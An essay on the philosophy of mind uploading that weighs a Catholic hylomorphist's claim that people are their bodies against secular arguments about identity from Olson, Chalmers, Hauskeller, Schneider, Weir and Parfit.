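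A thing's form, in this sense, is what makes its matter the kind of thing it is. The soul is the form that makes flesh and bone a living human being instead of a corpse. Aristotle compared body and soul to a piece of wax and the shape stamped on it, which are not two separate objects. Catholic Herald's *Only Jesus offers us a glorified body, not transhumanism* (2024) says that the Church endorsed this view at the Council of Vienne in 1311–12. The article contrasts it with David Hume's account, in which personal identity comes from an uninterrupted train of connected thoughts and someone's body could change beyond recognition without affecting this sense of identity. On the Aristotelian view, a person persists as the same living organism. Animalists agree, but their view doesn't require a soul.

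Hylomorphism gives Vukov an argument that uploading is impossible. If each of us is essentially a living human body, and a computer is not one, then nobody could become an upload. The conclusion follows, but someone who thinks she is essentially a stream of thoughts, or a brain, will reject the first premise. The examples of dancers and musicians won't persuade her, because they show only that the body matters to how people think.

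Recent Vatican documents also emphasise the body. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from "an integral vision of the human person". Commonweal's article on the note describes human intelligence as "self-reflective, embodied, and relational", and calls the idea that intelligence comes solely from the brain's physical operations an article of faith. Advocates of uploading usually accept some version of that idea, since a scan records only physical structure. They could answer that damage to particular parts of the brain takes away particular mental abilities, which is some evidence for the idea.

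The Vatican's International Theological Commission includes "Shaping one's identity starting from the body given" in the treatment of transhumanism in *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026). Western Kentucky Catholic (2026) quotes the commission's judgement that the transhumanist project "proves to be dehumanizing". Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) discusses transhumanism in a chapter on technology and dominance, and presents grace as the authentic way to become "more than human". Vukov told Crux that he loved the encyclical's contrast between the Tower of Babel, which people built out of pride, and the walls of Jerusalem, which Nehemiah's people rebuilt together so that worship could resume. He took the lesson to be that building new technologies is fine if it is done for the right ends. These are mainly judgements about how people should live, so someone could agree that uploading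 is dehumanising and still think that a person would survive it.

### Why the soul could not move into a machine

Catholics believe that the soul survives death and waits for the resurrection of the body. This belief seems to undermine the objection to uploading, because a soul that can exist without a body could presumably also exist in a machine.

A Thomist, a follower of Thomas Aquinas, would reply that the surviving soul is not a whole human being. Aquinas thought the soul could persist because understanding, unlike sight or digestion, isn't the work of any bodily organ. But he considered a soul without a body to be in an unnatural and incomplete state, and wrote in his commentary on First Corinthians that "my soul is not I". Thomists disagree about whether the person exists between death and resurrection or only the soul does. On either view, the resurrection restores the person because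 the same soul again gives life to a human body.

The soul is also not information that a scanner could record. A complete map of a brain's connections describes matter that the soul once made alive, and loading that map onto a computer does not transfer the soul. To be in the machine as it was in the body, the soul would have to make the machine a living human being. The soul could therefore survive the person's death and the computer could run the upload, but the two events would be unrelated. *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, which also draws on Aquinas, likewise denies that mind uploads would achieve true immortality.

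A believer might ask whether God could join the soul to the machine. Aristotle said that nobody could make a saw out of wool, and Thomists hold that a form needs suitable matter. But wool is unsuitable because it can't cut, and if silicon can do everything that neurons do, the example seems to support functionalism. Thomists have to add that a computer is an assembly of separate parts, whereas an organism is a single thing that grows and maintains itself. Even if God did join a soul to a computer, the person would survive because of a miracle rather than the scan.

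This reply is consistent but awkward. If understanding does not take place in any bodily organ, a perfect copy of the brain should not be able to understand anything. If the upload wrote good philosophy and explained its reasoning, a Thomist would have to say that it was imitating understanding without having any. Others would probably take its work as evidence against the theory.

Belief in souls also changes the transporter puzzle. According to the fifth step of the argument, nothing could make one copy Tom and not the other, but Tom's soul could do so if the man in Lima had it and the man in Oslo did not. Vukov can therefore ask which copy is really Tom without assuming anything absurd, but he can't rely on the duplication argument as easily as a philosopher who doesn't believe in souls.

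### Nectome and the gnostics

Vukov told OSV News that Nectome's plan to preserve memories was "a kind of warped resurrection". The Christian hope that God will restore the whole person, including the body, helps explain this description. Memories are important to a life story, but on the hylomorphic view they are not the soul, and a record of them is no more the person than a very detailed diary would be.

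Some supporters of the company expect much more than a record. Its backers include Sam Altman, who said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud", and it received a US government grant of nearly $1 million, according to Global Sisters Report. As of 2026, nobody has turned a preserved human brain into a running upload.

Vukov mentions Nectome alongside cryonics, but his claim about the body does not apply equally to both. If doctors could revive a frozen customer, she would wake up in her own body rather than as a copy. A hylomorphist could accept that she had survived, or had come back to life. Vukov's moral objections to pursuing endless life would still apply, but they don't show that she is someone else.

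Vukov's comparison of transhumanists with the ancient gnostics, for whom "matter doesn't matter", fits uploading better than it fits most transhumanist projects. Global Sisters Report applies it to Bryan Johnson, but he takes such care of his liver and his sleep that he can hardly think his body does not matter. Someone who plans to leave her body and live on a server is closer to the gnostics. But the gnostics wanted to free a spirit, and most advocates of uploading do not believe in spirits. They think that a mind always needs something physical to run on, and that a computer would do as well as a brain.

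Vukov also said that transhumanists share a "fear of and obsession with death". The column gives two examples, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who lost his father early, and the investor Peter Thiel, who was three when his father told him that everything dies. These stories may explain why the two men want to live forever, but fearing death doesn't make someone wrong about whether uploading would work.

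## How secular philosophers object to uploading

Several philosophers who don't appeal to the soul also deny or doubt that anyone could survive as an upload. Some of their arguments would support Vukov's claims about the body better than his own examples do, but others start from premises that he can't accept.

### People as animals

In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson (2017) grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person. He then asks whether any of us could become that person. He points out that there might be gods even if none of us could become one.

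He thinks we could not, because people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as a human body does through eating and breathing, but it can't replace all of it at once and still exist. Moving a material thing requires moving at least some of its matter. Nobody could send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. Uploading transfers only information, so it can't move a person either.

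Olson argues that people appear to be animals, which is the starting point of animalism. The animal you see in the mirror has your size and weight and does whatever you do, and the obvious explanation is that you are that animal. A scan might leave the animal unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it can't turn the animal into information.

A familiar objection to animalism doesn't help the case for uploading. The objection is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would seem to go with it and leave most of the animal behind. But if you are a brain, you are still soft tissue, which a scanner can't turn into information either.

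Vukov's remark that "we are our bodies" could summarize animalism. Olson's argument supports Vukov's position better than Vukov's own examples of dancers and musicians do, and an atheist can accept every step of it. Vukov can accept Olson's conclusion but not quite his first premise, because Olson means that we consist entirely of matter, and Vukov says that we are "not just bodies".

### People as patterns

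Transhumanists often reply that a person is the pattern in the matter, not the matter itself. Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The shape lasts for years, though the water changes every moment. On this view, the same pattern might appear first in a brain and later in a computer.

In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider tests this view with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He looks forward to his new life, but after the scan he is still in his original body. The android gets his legal identity, and the original man goes to a colony on the moon for the rest of his life. Both have Jake's pattern, but only one can be Jake, so Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough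 to make someone Jake.

Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who walks out of the laboratory follows such a path, and the android does not. She says this requirement would rule out surviving any kind of uploading. That conclusion seems too hasty for gradual replacement, because a brain that surgeons rebuild inside the same skull still follows a continuous path.

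A defender could say that both are Jake, just as two volumes on different shelves are both *Moby-Dick*. Olson agrees that this would remove the contradiction, but argues that it would also remove the difference between a person and a replica. He imagines two societies with the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question, because its members feel the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing, and if people are patterns, both would get Wittgenstein himself.

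Olson's main objection is that patterns can't change. When someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change their arrangement, but squareness does not become circular. People do change, for example when they fall asleep and wake up, so a person can at most be a thing that has a pattern. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, similarly argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which most leading theories of personal identity deny. These arguments support Vukov's claim that a person is not an abstract intelligence, which he made on television without arguing for it.

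### Similar experiences and the same self

In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) doubts that a working copy of a brain would have experiences like the original's, and doubts even more that it would be the same self.

On experience, Hauskeller discusses Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China pass signals to one another according to rules, and together reproduce the workings of a single brain. If functionalism is true, a mind should result. Hauskeller finds this absurd but doesn't count it as a refutation, because nobody has tried it. He leaves the matter to experiment, which makes him more cautious than Vukov. He also warns that a conscious copy might have different experiences from the original, just as two paintings can look identical and be about different things. But a painting's subject depends partly on its history, and it isn't obvious that an experience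 such as the taste of coffee does.

Chalmers has a stronger argument on the other side. He asks what would happen to a patient's consciousness during gradual replacement with silicon parts, if his behaviour never changed. There are three possibilities:

- Consciousness vanishes suddenly, in which case replacing one tiny part could extinguish a whole mind.
- It fades, in which case a patient might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the red of a tomato.
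- It stays throughout.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects within a system, not on the system's material. He says that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks simulated consciousness would likewise be real consciousness.

Žalec (2025), in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, uses John Searle's opposite comparison, that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. Neither comparison settles which kind of thing consciousness is. Žalec adds that there is no evidence of consciousness without biological processes. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either.

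Vukov's rejection of functionalism suggests a reply, though this is a reconstruction. The silicon parts would make the patient praise the tomato whether or not he saw red, so his praise isn't evidence that he does. If his beliefs faded along with his experience, he would have lost part of his mind rather than become mistaken about it. A drawback of this reply is that a patient who jokes with the nurses and remembers their birthdays might have lost half his mind without anyone being able to tell.

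Apart from this, Hauskeller doubts that copying the contents of a mind would copy the self they belong to. Two people absorbed in the same novel might have the same thoughts for an hour, but they would not become one person. He grants that *Ulysses* survives the loss of one copy, but he thinks a mind needs a self it belongs to, as a book needs a reader.

This owner sounds rather like a soul. Hauskeller instead regards the self as an embodied being that still exists during dreamless sleep, and he accuses supporters of uploading of separating mind from body. He says we love people for things like how they hold a knife or sip their tea. This is close to Vukov's point about dancers and has the same weakness. Hauskeller himself says that the best result of uploading would be a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". That is a reason not to want uploading, but it doesn't prove that the person has died.

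Žalec tries to show that the body is essential by appealing to the "lived body", the body as a person experiences it from within. He observes that the lived body can extend beyond the physical one, as when an amputee feels pain in a missing leg. But if people can feel a missing leg, perhaps an upload could feel a whole body without having one.

Hauskeller also offers a secular version of Vukov's doubts about living forever, which makes no assumption about how long people were meant to live. In *Transhumanist Immortality*, García-Barranquero (2021) discusses what Hauskeller calls the "immortalist fallacy", which is to infer that people want to live forever because they don't want to die. A woman might always want to be alive the following week and still dislike the idea of never dying.

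### Replacing the brain gradually

Chalmers's best case for survival is also a gradual one. In his example, doctors replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same work, and Dave*ₙ* is the patient after *n* months. If Dave₁ is Dave, Dave₂ is Dave₁ and so on, then Dave₁₀₀, whose brain is wholly artificial, is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the small replacements killed him. The steps could be as small as a single neuron, and we all lose neurons without anyone suspecting that we have died.

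Chalmers strengthens the case by supposing that Dave has a single, continuous stream of consciousness throughout the process. Chalmers then speeds the process up from years to hours, and then to seconds. If there is no speed at which survival turns into death, Dave should survive even an instant replacement. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive the gradual version, but unsure enough about the instant one that he would hesitate to undergo it.

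Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon would perform the functions of neurons, but Weir says this matters only if preserving those functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Hauskeller makes a similar point about water, which stays liquid as it cools one degree at a time and then freezes.

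These replies show that a series of harmless-looking steps can include a fatal one, but not that this series does. We can see water freeze, and a man whose brain was turning into Lego would soon stop talking. Silicon would cause no visible change, so a critic needs an independent reason to think that Dave had gone. Weir, drawing on Joseph Corabi and Schneider, suggests that the stream of consciousness might pass to a new owner partway through. That is possible, but it could also happen to any of us overnight.

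Olson doubted that anyone would accept gradual uploading but reject the all-at-once kind. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends roughly that combination, using the idea of immanent causation. In Olson's version, a material thing must help cause its own continued existence, and outside causes can contribute but are not enough alone. A half-converted brain can help cause its own continued existence, whereas a scanned brain plays no further part once a technician has the data.

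The location of the new parts also matters. If the circuits sit inside Dave's skull and keep his lungs and heart working, an animalist can treat them as a very large prosthesis. Dave survives, but as an animal that will grow old and die. If the processing moves to a distant computer linked to his body by radio, the animal stays where it was, and Dave dies when it dies, even if the computer keeps producing speech.

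Vukov could say the same, since he accepts some fairly radical enhancements and holds that the body is part of the person. He could allow artificial neurons as a treatment for dementia, for example, and still deny that the patient could survive without his body. He would have to say that the person died when the body did, even if the computer finished a sentence the person had begun, which Chalmers would find very hard to believe.

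The table sets out where the four philosophers stand. Vukov's verdicts are all inferred, because he doesn't distinguish the three procedures.

| Would the person survive as the upload? | Vukov | Olson | Hauskeller | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan that destroys the brain | No: the body is part of the person (inferred) | No: none of the person's matter reaches the computer | Very probably not: the self is not information | Unsure, leaning towards yes: the arguments conflict |
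| Scan that spares the brain | No: the person remains a living body (inferred) | No: the animal stays behind | Very probably not: a similar mind can be another self (inferred) | Unsure: the person may survive as both |
| Gradual replacement | No: the person lasts only as long as the human body (inferred) | No: an animal cannot become a computer (inferred) | Very probably not: the final step copies the self | Probably yes: consciousness continues throughout |

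### Whether identity matters

Defenders of uploading can draw a different reply from Derek Parfit's work, admitting that the upload would be someone else but denying that this matters. Parfit would say that if one upload would be as good as ordinary survival, making a second can't make the outcome as bad as death, even though neither of the two uploads can be the original person. He concludes that we should care about continuity of memory, character and intentions, and not about identity itself.

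Olson takes this reply seriously. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), a later chapter, he asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us to a computer. In the earlier paper, he imagines kidnappers who will scan his brain without harming it and then let him choose whether they torture him or the resulting computer person. If uploading preserved everything that matters, a completely selfish person would have no preference, but Olson would much rather they tortured the computer person.

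Most readers would probably choose as Olson does. But people have only ever woken up in their own bodies, and the choice may reflect that habit more than their real interests. Olson admits that he is not very confident about these cases and may be wrong about what matters. His argument that nobody can move to a computer doesn't depend on these cases.

Weir uses Parfit's work against transhumanists, contrasting two views of identity. On the intuitive view, whether a future person will be you is an all-or-nothing fact, perhaps one about an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, your survival is like that of a nation. Whether England was the same nation after 1066 depends on how much continuity we require, and our answer will be partly arbitrary.

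According to Weir, transhumanists need both views. They use the revisionary one to argue that an upload could be you, because it would continue your psychology. But they also describe death as a tragedy and promise readers a wonderful future of their own, which makes sense only on the intuitive view. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for instance, is signed "Your Possible Future Self". Weir argues that if survival depends partly on how we choose to use words, it can't be worth so much.

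The philosopher Ernest Sosa answers that someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir prefers the example of someone who prizes amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably lose interest. His example fits people who value survival because they believe in something like a soul, but it fits less well with the many people who have never believed in souls and still don't want to die.

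Vukov could answer Parfit without mentioning the soul by extending his argument about equal worth, though this too is a reconstruction. If a person's worth doesn't rest on her features, then preserving her features in a computer doesn't preserve what we valued. For example, a widower offered an exact duplicate of his wife might still want his wife herself. Parfit could reply that the widower's attachment rests on the same mistake about identity, and that a person's equal moral worth doesn't determine what she should want for her own future.

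### What the soul adds

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) report a one-time survey of 1,007 people about a scientist who uploads himself. People who believed in an afterlife approved less than those who thought death was the end (3.91 against 4.58 on a seven-point scale). Approval was also lower among people with a stronger sense that their own lives matter in the universe. The survey helps explain attitudes to uploading, which may partly reflect views about suicide, but it doesn't test any argument about whether the scientist survived.

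For Vukov, the soul explains why survival is all or nothing and why it matters so much. It also helps him distinguish uploading from the resurrection of the dead, which Olson compares because in both cases someone whose body has perished is supposed to continue elsewhere. A Christian who relied on animalism alone would have to explain why resurrection was a better hope than uploading, but Vukov can say that the soul persists and that God restores the body. Weir similarly notes that theists can rely on God to get them to the next world, while transhumanists have only technology and no means of tracking souls.

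Unlike Olson, Vukov has to explain carefully what a soul is. On the hylomorphic view, the soul is a form, which sounds much like a pattern, and a computer might share a pattern. Thomists reply that each human soul is an individual, so two people with exactly the same arrangement of atoms would have two souls.

Vukov's belief in the soul also means that he shares fewer premises with other philosophers. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a "further-fact" view, the one that best fits belief in souls. The survey also asked about a teleporter that rebuilds travellers from new matter. Of those who held a biological view, 70 per cent thought the traveller would die, compared with 47 per cent of those who held a further-fact view.

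The difference may arise because, if identity depends on a soul, the soul might pass to the copy. Vukov can rule this out by adding that a human soul needs a human body. But anyone who already thinks people are human bodies can reject uploading without appealing to a soul.
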